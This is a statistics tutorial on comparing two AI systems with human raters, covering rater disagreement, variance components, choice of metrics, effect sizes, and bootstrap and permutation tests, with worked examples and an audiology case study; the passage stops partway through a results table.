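# Comparing two AI systems with human raters: p-values, confidence intervals and effect sizes when raters disagree

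## What is compared, and where the uncertainty comes from

Researchers often decide which of two AI systems is better by using human raters, also called annotators. The raters either judge the systems' outputs or supply the answers used to score them. Raters disagree, and a different group of raters or set of prompts might have produced a different winner. Statistical methods help estimate how much the result depends on the choice of raters and prompts.

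Human evaluation of generated text is still common, although automated judges are now used slightly more often. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. In 2025, 43% of the papers used human evaluation and 46% used a language model as the judge. Human ratings can also be used to check a model judge, but only 16% explicitly did this.

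### Two set-ups

In the more direct set-up, raters see both systems' outputs for the same item (one test case, such as a prompt) and either score each output or choose the one they prefer. With scores, the result is the average of A's score minus B's. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 responses to mental-health prompts, 90 from each of four language models, on eight 5-point scales, without knowing which model had written each response.

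In the other set-up, the raters never see the systems' outputs. They label the items instead, for instance by marking comments as toxic or not, and these labels become the reference labels, often called gold labels. The systems respond to the same items, and a metric (a formula such as the share of matching labels) scores how closely each system matches the human labels. If G stands for the human labels and δ for a metric on which higher is better, the comparison is δ(A, G) − δ(B, G). *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) does too, and points out that the comparison involves three sets of data, all of which vary.

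Disagreement in the reference labels also limits the score that any system can reach. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an automated scorer called JEV tries to match human choices between pairs of statements. On the 140 pairs that raters judged more than once, two judgements of the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time. No scorer could have matched more than 87.1% of those judgements. JEV matched 80.1%, so it missed about a fifth of them but scored only seven points below the maximum.

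### What a majority vote hides

Suppose three raters score systems A and B on four items, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's score, then B's.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority prefers | Mean of A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 5, 4 | 3, 4 | A | +0.33 |
| 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | A | 0.00 |
| 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | A | +0.33 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | B | −1.67 |

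By majority vote, A wins three items to one, but the twelve individual verdicts split six to six, and the average score difference favours B by 0.25 points. The majority vote discards the margins, because a two-to-one split and a unanimous verdict each count as one item. It also discards most of Rater 3's verdicts, since Rater 3 preferred B on every item but was in the majority only once. The vote correctly shows that A wins over most raters on most items. It doesn't show which system gets the higher ratings, and a reader who sees only the three-to-one result can't tell that the two answers differ.

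The same thing happens to reference labels under majority voting, which keeps whichever label the most raters chose. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) calls it a strong baseline, but repeats a warning that it may drown out valid minority voices. Voting also changes how good a system looks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more closely with a label that at least two of three human coders had chosen than with the individual coders. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, but voting had removed some of the variation between coders.

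### Where the variation comes from

Systems do better on some items than on others, so a new sample of items would give a somewhat different result. Whether this counts as uncertainty depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator who is interested only in the benchmark's own questions can treat the items as fixed. Most people who say "A is better than B" mean something closer to a claim about the wider population.

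Raters also differ in how harshly they score. Across everything they scored, the most lenient of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave an average score 0.547 points higher than the strictest. Much of this difference cancels when each rater scores both systems, because a harsh rater is harsh to both, but a tendency to favour one system, like Rater 3's, remains. Differences in harshness may also be larger for one system than for the other. The psychiatrists' scores for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI were more spread out for GPT-5 (a mean absolute deviation of 0.921) than for Grok-4 (0.758).

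Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five raters each scored 60 images a second time. Their new scores correlated 0.788 on average with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different raters, so some of the apparent disagreement between raters comes from individual raters' inconsistency. Self-agreement can be much lower. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert label passages of three Sumerian myths three times, at gaps of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the expert's own labels was between 0.17 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was one reader doing a very interpretive task, so I would not expect the figure to carry over to tasks such as rating chatbot answers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues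 (2023) argue for measuring self-agreement as well as agreement between raters.

The systems also add randomness, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this randomness from the variation between questions. Averaging over repeated outputs reduces the randomness but not the variation between questions. Comparing two similar systems question by question can greatly reduce the latter, since they tend to do well on the same questions. If an evaluator collects only one output per system per question, every rater sees that same output, so the evaluator cannot tell a lucky output from a favourable question.

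### Error or opinion

Some disagreement comes from raters' mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and later reviewed them. They found errors in their own labels on 188 items (37.6%) and rejected one another's labels on 258.

Other disagreement remains after any amount of checking. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for cases where people really disagree, the matter is subjective, or more than one answer is plausible. The disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists fits this description. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for stating limits, and explained in an interview that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A colleague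 thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but a calibration session is unlikely to remove this one.

In a significance test, rater error and real differences of opinion both count as spread in the ratings. Better instructions can reduce error, but when raters hold different opinions, the result depends partly on whom the evaluator asks.

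### Who rates what

Let N be the number of items, K the number of ratings per item and R the number of different people in the rater pool. Take 200 items with 5 ratings each, so 1,000 ratings in all. Three designs produce them:

- In a *crossed* design every rater judges every item, so 5 people do all the work. DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 raters all labelled for safety, has this form.
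- In a *nested* design each item gets its own fresh raters, which takes 1,000 people. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, assume independence of this kind, as when each person in a large pool rates at most one item.
- In a *batched* design one group judges one block of items and another group judges the next. With blocks of 20 and a new group for each, it takes 50 people. Raters labelled the Stanford toxicity dataset of social media comments in batches of 20.

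The three spreadsheets can look identical if nobody recorded which rater gave each rating. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that standard practice often lacks persistent rater identifiers, and without them an analyst cannot see that the same person's tendency affects the ratings of many items.

### A running example

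Each rater scores both systems' outputs on a 5-point scale, and one rating means the resulting difference, A's score minus B's. For rater *j* on item *i*,

*d*ᵢⱼ = 0.1 + itemᵢ + raterⱼ + residualᵢⱼ

The true mean difference is 0.1 in A's favour. The other terms average zero, and their variances, the *variance components*, are:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
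| Between items | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20% |
| Between raters | 0.04 | 0.20 | 3% |
| Residual | 0.96 | 0.98 | 77% |

The rater component reflects each person's general lean towards A or B. Its standard deviation is twice the true difference, even though the component looks negligible. If leans follow a bell curve, about 31% of raters would favour B even after judging an unlimited number of items. The residual combines a rater's reaction to a particular item with that rater's momentary inconsistency, and separating the two would require the same person to rate the same item again. A large residual is plausible, as *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that individual differences on certain items may drive much of the variation in labels, more than rater characteristics or items alone.

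The variance in ratings of single outputs can break down quite differently. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating language learners' responses, finds variances of 0.871 between responses, 0.145 between raters and 0.391 residual, so differences between responses account for 62% of the total. Subtracting B's score from A's removes whatever makes an item easy or hard for both systems, and often leaves a smaller signal and a lot of noise.

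To illustrate the basic terms, suppose an evaluator runs the nested version, with 200 items and a new set of 5 raters for each, and observes a mean difference of exactly 0.1. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed mean difference and the true one, is √((0.25 + 1.00/5)/200), or about 0.047.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the systems do not differ. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. It is not the probability that the systems are equal. Here the p-value is 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies; here it runs from 0.007 to 0.193. The *effect size* is the size of the difference, here 0.1 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation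 of a single rating difference (the square root of 1.25) gives a standardized effect size of 0.09, which is small.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates it by simulating 200 experiments and calculating the proportion that produce a significant effect. Power is about 56% in the running example, so a study with the same design but new items and raters would miss the difference nearly half the time, even though the original p-value is low. Homan and colleagues use 90% power as their threshold.

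The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data instead of using a formula like the one above. The analyst draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, so some ratings appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the difference. After many repetitions, the spread of these differences estimates how much the result would vary if the study were repeated. Jafari and colleagues used 2,000 such draws for their confidence intervals.

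### The usual three to five ratings

Evaluators commonly collect three to five ratings per item and combine them into one label by plurality vote, which keeps the most frequent answer. Wein and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with 5 responses each because they considered those numbers typical. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues trace the practice to a 2008 paper by Snow and colleagues, and object that it belongs to the machine learning literature, not the evaluation literature.

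Three ratings are enough for some purposes. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the average of three raters has a reliability of .87, meaning that 87% of its variance reflects real differences between responses, once differences in the raters' overall severity are set aside. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, also finds panels of three sufficient in practice. But for the running example, the same reliability formula gives only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.96/3), or .44, so three raters who can tell good answers from bad may still be poor at identifying the items on which A beats B.

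In *Building better AI benchmarks*, published by Google Research on March 31, 2026, Korn and Welty argue that one to five raters per item are often too few to capture natural disagreement. They add that a plurality label hides this disagreement, since two comments can both be labeled "toxic" even when a much larger share of raters chose that label for one than for the other. A comparison that ignores this variation may give a different result when another team repeats it. Korn and Welty conclude from simulations that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item, though the number depends on the metric. The simulations score systems against reference labels, so this figure does not directly apply when raters score the outputs themselves.

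## Choose the measure of difference between the systems

The same ratings can favour system A on one measure and system B on another, so an evaluator has to decide which difference matters before testing whether it is significant. The available measures depend on whether raters score the systems' outputs or supply reference labels.

### When raters score the outputs

The *mean rating difference* averages the rating differences *d*ᵢⱼ over all items and raters:

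D = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ

The mean difference is the average number of points by which raters prefer A. It reflects the size of the differences but not how they are spread across items, so a small advantage on every item can produce the same mean as a large advantage on a few. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and raters may not use the scale that way.

The *win rate* answers a different question: on what share of items does A do better?

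W = (number of items on which A's average score is higher than B's) / N

In a win rate, a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 3. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat ties and what counts as one contest. In the earlier example, A won three of four items by majority vote, but if we compare average scores, it wins two, ties one and loses one. Its win rate is then 50%, or 62.5% if a tie counts as half a win. A published win rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator explains these choices.

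### When human labels are the reference

Here the systems answer the same items as the raters, often answering each item several times. For one item, let *g*ₘ be the share of raters who chose label *m*, and *a*ₘ the share of system A's answers that were *m*. An evaluator computes the metrics below for each item, then averages each metric over the items.

- *Accuracy* is 1 if the system's most frequent answer matches the raters' most frequent label, and 0 otherwise. It measures how often the system agrees with the majority, and discards both the size of the majority and the views of the minority. Precision, recall and F1 count errors label by label, but they usually start from the same vote and lose the same information.
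- *Mean absolute error* (MAE) is |ā − ḡ|, the distance between the system's average answer and the raters' average. It discards the spread of answers. If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 5, a system that always answers 3 has no error at all.
- *Total variation distance* is ½ Σₘ |*a*ₘ − *g*ₘ|. It is the share of the system's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. It discards the order of the labels: if every rater answers 1, a system that always answers 2 does as badly as one that always answers 5.
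- *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is Σₘ *g*ₘ ln(*g*ₘ/*a*ₘ). It measures how badly the system underestimates the answers that raters actually give. It also ignores the order of the labels.

Pandita and colleagues subtract B's score from A's for accuracy, where higher is better, and A's from B's for the three distances, where lower is better. A positive difference therefore always means A did better.

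Different papers use the same name for different formulas. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues leave out the ½ in total variation, which doubles every value. Their later paper on modelling annotators uses "MAE" for a distance between label distributions, while Homan and colleagues use it for the distance between averages, as above.

Suppose raters and systems label two comments as not toxic (0), somewhat toxic (0.5) or very toxic (1). The shares below are invented and listed in that order.

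| | Raters | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 90%, 5%, 5% |
| Comment 2 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 40%, 50%, 10% | 80%, 10%, 10% |

On comment 1, the raters' average is 0.25 and A's is 0.35, so A's absolute error is 0.10. Its total variation distance is ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10. Its KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.040. The same steps for the other comment and the other system give these averages:

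| Metric | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean absolute error | 0.075 | 0.163 | A |
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 0.30 | A |
| KL divergence | 0.031 | 0.342 | A |

B nearly always answers "not toxic", the most common human label on both comments, so its accuracy is perfect. A comes much closer to the human split but is marked wrong on comment 2 because it answers "toxic" slightly more often than "not toxic". Accuracy suits a filter that has to make one decision per comment, but B's perfect accuracy is misleading if the purpose is to estimate how many people would object to a comment.

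Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. Li, Yu and Li (2026) point out in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that when the shares of people choosing three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a system's choice of the second label or the third counts as the same error, although three times as many people chose the second.

An evaluator can also compute a win rate from any of these distances. Homan and colleagues count a win for A on each item where its absolute error is smaller than B's. In their illustration, A wins an item with errors of 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B, and still wins if a repeat of the study gives 0.11 and 0.12. The win rate is therefore steadier than the errors on such an item, but it doesn't measure how far apart the two systems' errors are.

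### Zeros, ordered labels and different scales

KL divergence becomes infinite if a system never gives an answer that even one rater gave. With five answers per item, this happens often. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) studies the Laplace estimator, a common remedy that adds one to the count of every label. With three possible labels, a system that answered "not toxic" five times out of five then gets shares of 6/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The divergence is now finite, but with few answers it depends heavily on the added counts.

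A simulation in *Forest vs Tree* shows how much K, the number of ratings per item, can affect the KL difference between systems. Pandita and colleagues modelled a dataset of job-related tweets with five possible labels and made system B worse by a fixed amount. With 250 ratings in total, the KL difference was 2.864 at one rating per item and 0.109 at 80. At one rating per item, every mismatch between system and rater involves a zero, so the larger figure probably reflects how zeros are handled more than how the systems differ.

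*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which systems predict how human labels are distributed. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers have since moved away from it. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the human labels, so the two metrics give the same difference between systems. The organisers cite evidence from *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (2024) that cross-entropy can produce "fairly paradoxical results", while Manhattan distance (total variation without the ½) behaves more intuitively, at least with two labels.

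For ordered scales, Leonardelli and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance. It depends on how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If all raters answer 1, a system that always answers 2 is at distance 1 and a system that always answers 5 is at distance 4. Total variation is the same for both systems, so Wasserstein distance is a better default for 5-point ratings when the whole distribution matters.

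Differences measured with different metrics are not comparable, even when the systems are the same. Pandita and colleagues simulated a system B by randomly changing 30% of its responses on DICES, the chatbot safety dataset. With 100 ratings on each of 10 items, the difference between the systems was 0.095 on their version of MAE, 0.799 on wins, and 0.117 on Jensen-Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but stays finite when a share is zero.

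### Why a perfect system still has an error

Even if a system reproduces the human distribution exactly, its K answers and the raters' K answers are separate samples, so they can differ by chance. With K = 5, for example, the raters might split three to two on an item where the system splits four to one. Distances are never negative, so these chance differences cannot cancel across items. The expected distance is therefore above zero at any finite K, unless everyone always gives the same answer.

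Li and colleagues give an exact formula for the expected squared distance between the label shares from a sample of people and the full human distribution. If *m* people label each item, it is J/*m*, where J is the average over items of 1 − Σₖ *g*ₖ² and *g*ₖ is the share of the full human distribution on label *k*. If the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every item, J is 0.54, so the expected squared distance is 0.108 with five labels per item and 0.0054 with 100. These figures double if the reference is itself a sample of the same size.

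The formula also helps to interpret a system's score, because dividing J by the system's squared distance gives the number of human labels per item that would do equally well. For a panel of 32 language models on three language-inference tasks, that number was only 2.3 to 3.8.

Absolute distances shrink more slowly as the number of ratings grows. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves that the expected sum of absolute differences between a sample's shares and the true shares is at most √(number of labels/number of ratings). For three labels, this bound is 0.77 with five ratings and 0.17 with 100. Halving the bound takes four times as many ratings.

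This chance error also hides part of the difference between systems. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and vary on each item with a standard deviation of 0.2. System A's responses have the same distribution as the human ratings, and system B's are 0.05 higher. With K human ratings and K responses from each system, the difference between A's average and the human average has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2/K). The expected absolute value of a normally distributed difference centred on zero is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. At K = 5, A's expected absolute difference from the human average is therefore 0.80 × 0.126, or about 0.101.

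| K | A's expected error | B's expected error | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.043 |

B is 0.05 too high in every row, but at low K, chance often pushes its average back towards the human average, which hides most of the shift. The measured gap grows from 0.008 at K = 5 to 0.028 at K = 100 and approaches 0.05 only with very many ratings. Two studies of the same systems could therefore report gaps that differ more than threefold because one collected more ratings per item. The effect also influences which metrics benefit from extra ratings.

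Unequal numbers of responses are worse because they can create a gap where none exists, so both systems need the same number of responses per item. For example, an evaluator might use 100 human ratings per item to compare two systems that both match the human distribution exactly. If the evaluator samples one system 100 times per item and the other 5 times, their expected errors are 0.023 and 0.073. That false gap of 0.05 is larger than the visible gap between A and B at K = 100.

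Other measures avoid the problem. The mean signed difference between A's and B's responses is 0.05 on average at any K, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. Squared error also works in this example, because the chance part is 2 × 0.04/K for both systems and cancels when one system's error is subtracted from the other's. This leaves 0.05², or 0.0025, at every K.

Accuracy also depends on K because the majority of a few raters can differ from the majority of people. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% the other, a majority of five raters will favour the less popular label about 32% of the time. A system that always chose the more popular label would then score only 68% on such items. Pandita and colleagues found that raw scores generally improved as K rose, but accuracy rose for both systems, so the gap between them could narrow. More ratings can therefore reduce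 the difference in accuracy even as they increase the difference in total variation.

### Raw and standardised effect sizes

A raw effect size, such as the 0.1 points in the running example, is in units of the rating scale, so a reader who knows the scale can judge whether it matters. Dividing it by a standard deviation allows comparison between studies with different scales, but there are several standard deviations to choose from in the same data.

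For paired scores, a common choice is Cohen's *d*_z, which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines as the mean of the differences divided by their standard deviation. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes it as a signal-to-noise measure and notes that, unlike the *t*-statistic, it does not grow with the sample size, which here is the number of items. But *d*_z does grow with the number of ratings per item if the analyst averages each item's ratings first, because averaging reduces the noise in the denominator.

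In the running example with fresh raters for each item, the standard deviation of the item averages is √(0.25 + 1.00/K):

| K | Standard deviation of item averages | 0.1 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The standardised effect doubles between K = 1 and K = 50, although the systems have not changed. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes the same problem in psychology experiments, where *d* depends on how many observations the researcher averages. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), some values of *d* exceeded 5 because each observation was a mean over about 467 test items. The study relied on absolute differences instead.

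One remedy, from Westfall, Judd and Kenny, is to divide the difference by the square root of the sum of all the variance components. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* gives a worked example in which a difference of 16.029 and a total variance of about 34,109 produce a *d* of 0.087. In the running example, this method gives the standardised effect of 0.09 reported earlier, which does not depend on the number of ratings.

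Another choice is whether to divide the mean difference by the spread of the differences, which gives *d*_z, or by the spread of the original scores. Scores for A and B usually rise and fall together, so their differences vary less than the scores do. According to *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, *d*_z is about 1.5 times as large as a *d* based on the original scores when the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, and about twice as large at 0.9.

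Evaluators should report the raw difference and the rating scale first. If a standardised difference is also useful, the best denominator is the standard deviation of a single rating difference, including the variation between items and raters, and evaluators should name the denominator they used. Those who divide by the standard deviation of item averages should state K beside the result. Publishing the variance components would let readers convert between the two standardised figures.

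### When raters agree on the winner but not the margin

A recent medical evaluation shows how much these measures can differ on real ratings. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-5-based system with 17 practising audiologists. In each of 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English, the system and one of the audiologists each held a text consultation with the same simulated patient. Four audiologists rated the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI, and two of the four scored each consultation. Some of these raters had also held consultations. They never rated their own, but using raters who had not taken part would have made the comparison cleaner.

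On a 5-point composite score, the AI averaged 4.30 and the human audiologists 2.96, a difference of 1.35 before rounding. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, and *d* was 1.84. For each rater, the table gives the results for the cases where that person scored both consultations, then the overall difference without that rater.

| Rater | Cases | AI minus human | *d* | AI scored higher | Overall difference without this rater |
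|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 28 | +1.19 | 1.37 | 25 | +1.36 |
| R2 | 30 | +0.64 | 1.30 | 25 | +1.60 |
| R3 | 26 | +2.34 | 3.23 | 26 | +1.10 |
| R4 | 31 | +1.38 | 2.14 | 31 | +1.32 |

All four raters favoured the AI, but R3's average difference was more than three and a half times R2's. With any one rater removed, the overall difference was between 1.10 and 1.60 points. The direction of the difference is therefore much more certain than its size. The four averages have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, roughly half the overall difference, whereas in the running example the spread between raters is twice the true difference.

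Some of that spread may arise because the raters did not all score the same cases. R3 scored only Chinese consultations, where the AI's advantage was 1.75 points, compared with 0.91 in English. Without R3, the Chinese figure fell to about 1.3. The data cannot show whether R3 was unusually severe or, as a native speaker, noticed faults that others missed.

The win rate was 100% in both languages, so it does not show the difference between them. It falls to 93% when each rater's judgement of a case is counted separately, as the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 such pairs, tied in 3 and lost 5. On a separate count of seven yes-or-no safety items, the AI averaged 6.46 and the humans 5.39, yet the AI's win rate was only 53%. This rate includes only outright wins, and ties were common on the individual safety items, so 53% does not mean the AI and the humans were evenly matched.

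Standardising also hides the raters' disagreement about the size of the AI's advantage. R1's raw difference was nearly twice R2's, but their values of *d* were almost equal, at 1.37 and 1.30, because R2's differences varied less from case to case.

The scoring scheme may have favoured the AI. Before the test, the developers improved the system using the same 21-item rubric that the raters later applied, and several of the system's rules correspond directly to rubric items. The human audiologists never saw the rubric. The 1.35-point difference therefore reflects criteria that only the AI had been tuned to meet, and blinding the raters does not remove that advantage.

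## Compute a p-value by resampling items and ratings

A simple formula gives the standard error of the mean rating difference, and the p-value can be calculated from that standard error. Many other metrics have no such formula, especially when the human labels and both systems' responses all vary. Wein and colleagues proposed resampling instead. Their procedure simulates two sets of results, one from repeats of the actual study and one from studies of two interchangeable systems. The less the two sets overlap, the smaller the p-value.

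### The procedure

The data are N items, each with K human labels, K responses from system A and K from system B.

1. Choose a metric, and define the difference between the systems' scores so that a positive value favours A.
2. Draw N items from the test set with replacement. For each one, keep all the human labels and system responses, or resample those too.
3. Compute the difference between A and B on this new dataset. This is an *alternative score*.
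4. For each drawn item, put A's and B's responses into one pool. Draw K responses from the pool for a mock system A and K for a mock system B, and leave the human labels as they were in step 2.
5. Compute the difference between the mock systems. This is a *null score*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, for example 1,000.
7. For each alternative score, find the share of null scores that are at least as large. The average of these shares is the reported p-value.

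When raters score the outputs directly, there are no reference labels, so Homan and colleagues suggest using the ratings each system received. The pool in step 4 then contains those ratings.

For item 4 in the earlier four-item example, three raters gave A scores of 3, 2 and 2 and gave B three 4s, so A's average was 1.67 points lower. Pooling these scores gives 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4. One random split gives mock A the scores 4, 2, 4 and mock B the scores 3, 4, 2, a difference of +0.33. Over many splits, the difference averages zero.

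The published pseudocode counts how often alternative scores exceed null scores, which gives a small p-value for a better system A only if lower scores are better, as with errors. For accuracy, it should count how often null scores exceed alternative scores. The pseudocode also doesn't specify how to "keep all" K responses when the pool holds 2K. Shuffling the pool and giving half to each mock system is a natural choice.

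### Interchangeable systems and equally good systems

The null hypothesis behind step 4 is that, on each item, both systems' responses come from the same distribution. Wein and colleagues chose this hypothesis deliberately, and in a version of their abstract on Google's research site they criticise earlier work for testing "equality of probabilities" instead. But people who compare AI systems usually want to know which one performs better, and two systems can perform equally well even if their responses come from different distributions.

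Suppose A's ratings average half a point higher than B's on coding prompts and half a point lower on writing prompts, and that half the prompts are coding and half are writing. The systems are equally good on average, but their ratings come from different distributions on every prompt. Pooling makes the mock systems equal on every prompt, so the half-point differences largely disappear from the null scores.

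To calculate the effect, suppose there are 1,000 prompts with 5 ratings per system, and each system's ratings on a prompt vary independently with a variance of 0.5. The difference between one rating of each system then has a variance of 1.00 within a prompt, and the variance between prompts is 0.5² = 0.25, as in the running example with fresh raters.

- In the real data, the average difference on a prompt has a variance of 0.25 + 1.00/5 = 0.45. The standard error over 1,000 prompts is 0.0212.
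- In the pool, each system's average lies 0.25 from the overall average, so one rating has a variance of 0.5 + 0.25² = 0.5625. The difference between two averages of five has a variance of 2 × 0.5625/5 = 0.225, and the standard error is 0.0150.

The null scores are therefore too tightly clustered. A difference of 0.029 is outside the middle 95% of them, although it is only 1.4 true standard errors from zero. If an analyst compared the observed difference with the null scores, about 17% of studies would reach significance at the 5% level, half in favour of each system. The analyst would be right to conclude from these results that the systems are not interchangeable, but could be misled into thinking that one is better.

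The problem largely disappears if the evaluator is interested only in these 1,000 prompts. Variation between prompts then doesn't count as uncertainty, so the correct variance is 1.00/5 = 0.20, and the pooled value of 0.225 is slightly conservative.

Pooling can also make the null scores too spread out. When the same raters score both systems, their harshness cancels in the real comparison, but not if the mock systems receive ratings from different people.

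*Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) describes a similar problem with tests that shuffle observations between two groups. If the test uses the raw difference in means, it is a reliable large-sample test of equal means only when the groups have the same size or the same variance. Otherwise it can give too many false positives, or even identify the wrong group as better. For example, suppose A has 2 responses per item and B has 10, both have the same average on every item, and A's responses have four times the variance. Shuffling each item's 12 responses gives the null scores only 43% of the correct variance, so about 20% of studies would be significant at the 5% level.

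The usual remedy is to *studentize*, or divide each difference by its own standard error, recalculating that standard error after every shuffle. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) notes that this makes the shuffled and real results agree in large samples even when the distributions differ. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) adds that studentizing limits the risk of a conclusion in the wrong direction. In the coding and writing example, an analyst would divide each score by a standard error based on the spread of the prompt averages. Both collections would then have a standard deviation of about 1, and the false-positive rate would return to about 5%.

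### A paired permutation test

A simpler test swaps the systems' labels on whole items. If A and B are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which one carries the name "A" on a given item. Swapping the names reverses the sign of that item's difference and leaves its size unchanged. The test compares the observed result with the results of all possible swaps. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, review this and related tests, and define the p-value as

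p = (number of swap patterns with a result at least as extreme as the observed one) / (number of swap patterns)

The average differences on the four items in the earlier example were +0.33, 0.00, +0.33 and −1.67, with an overall mean of −0.25. Four items allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of swaps. In every pattern the mean is at least 0.25 points from zero, because the difference on item 4 is larger than the other three combined, so the two-sided p-value is 16/16 = 1. The smallest possible p-value with four items is 2/16 = 0.125, because the observed pattern and its mirror image are always equally extreme, so four items can never give a significant result.

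With 1,000 items, there are far too many patterns to list, so analysts draw a random sample of them. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test stays valid if the unswapped data count as one of the patterns. With 9,999 random patterns plus the unswapped data, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001.

Wein and colleagues reject standard paired tests such as McNemar's, which compares two systems' right and wrong answers, because these tests require a metric that applies to each item separately. A permutation test works with any metric, including F1 or a correlation. The analyst can swap the two systems' responses on randomly chosen items, leave the human labels unchanged and recompute the metric. The test also reflects disagreement between raters, because each item's difference already includes the noise in its ratings.

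For the mean rating difference, the test is exact if the item differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. Equal performance doesn't guarantee this, since A might be slightly better on nine items out of ten and much worse on the tenth. With many items, asymmetry matters little for a mean, because swapping preserves the size of every difference and therefore the variance. In the coding and writing example, the swapped results have the correct variance of 0.45 per prompt, twice that of the pooled null scores, and about 5% of studies reach significance.

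The paired permutation test is therefore the safer choice for a finished study with different raters for each item. It assumes that the item differences are independent, so it is unreliable when the same raters judge many items.

### How accurate the estimated p-values were

Wein and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data with 1,000 items. Each item had five responses from the raters and five from each system. Responses ran from 0 to 1. Each item had its own average, between 0 and 1, and its own standard deviation, between 0 and 0.2. System A's responses had the same distribution as the human ones. For system B, the simulator shifted each item's average up or down by a random amount. The maximum shift, called the perturbation, was 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.7.

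For each perturbation, the researchers estimated p-values from a single test set, using six resampling methods and eight metrics. They then calculated a "true" p-value by drawing many new datasets from the simulation's distributions. According to the README for their *Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET)*, an ordinary investigator could obtain only the resampled estimate, while the simulator can also provide the more accurate value.

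The table gives the smallest error that each resampling scheme achieved with any metric.

| Items | Ratings | No perturbation | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | One at random | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.003 |
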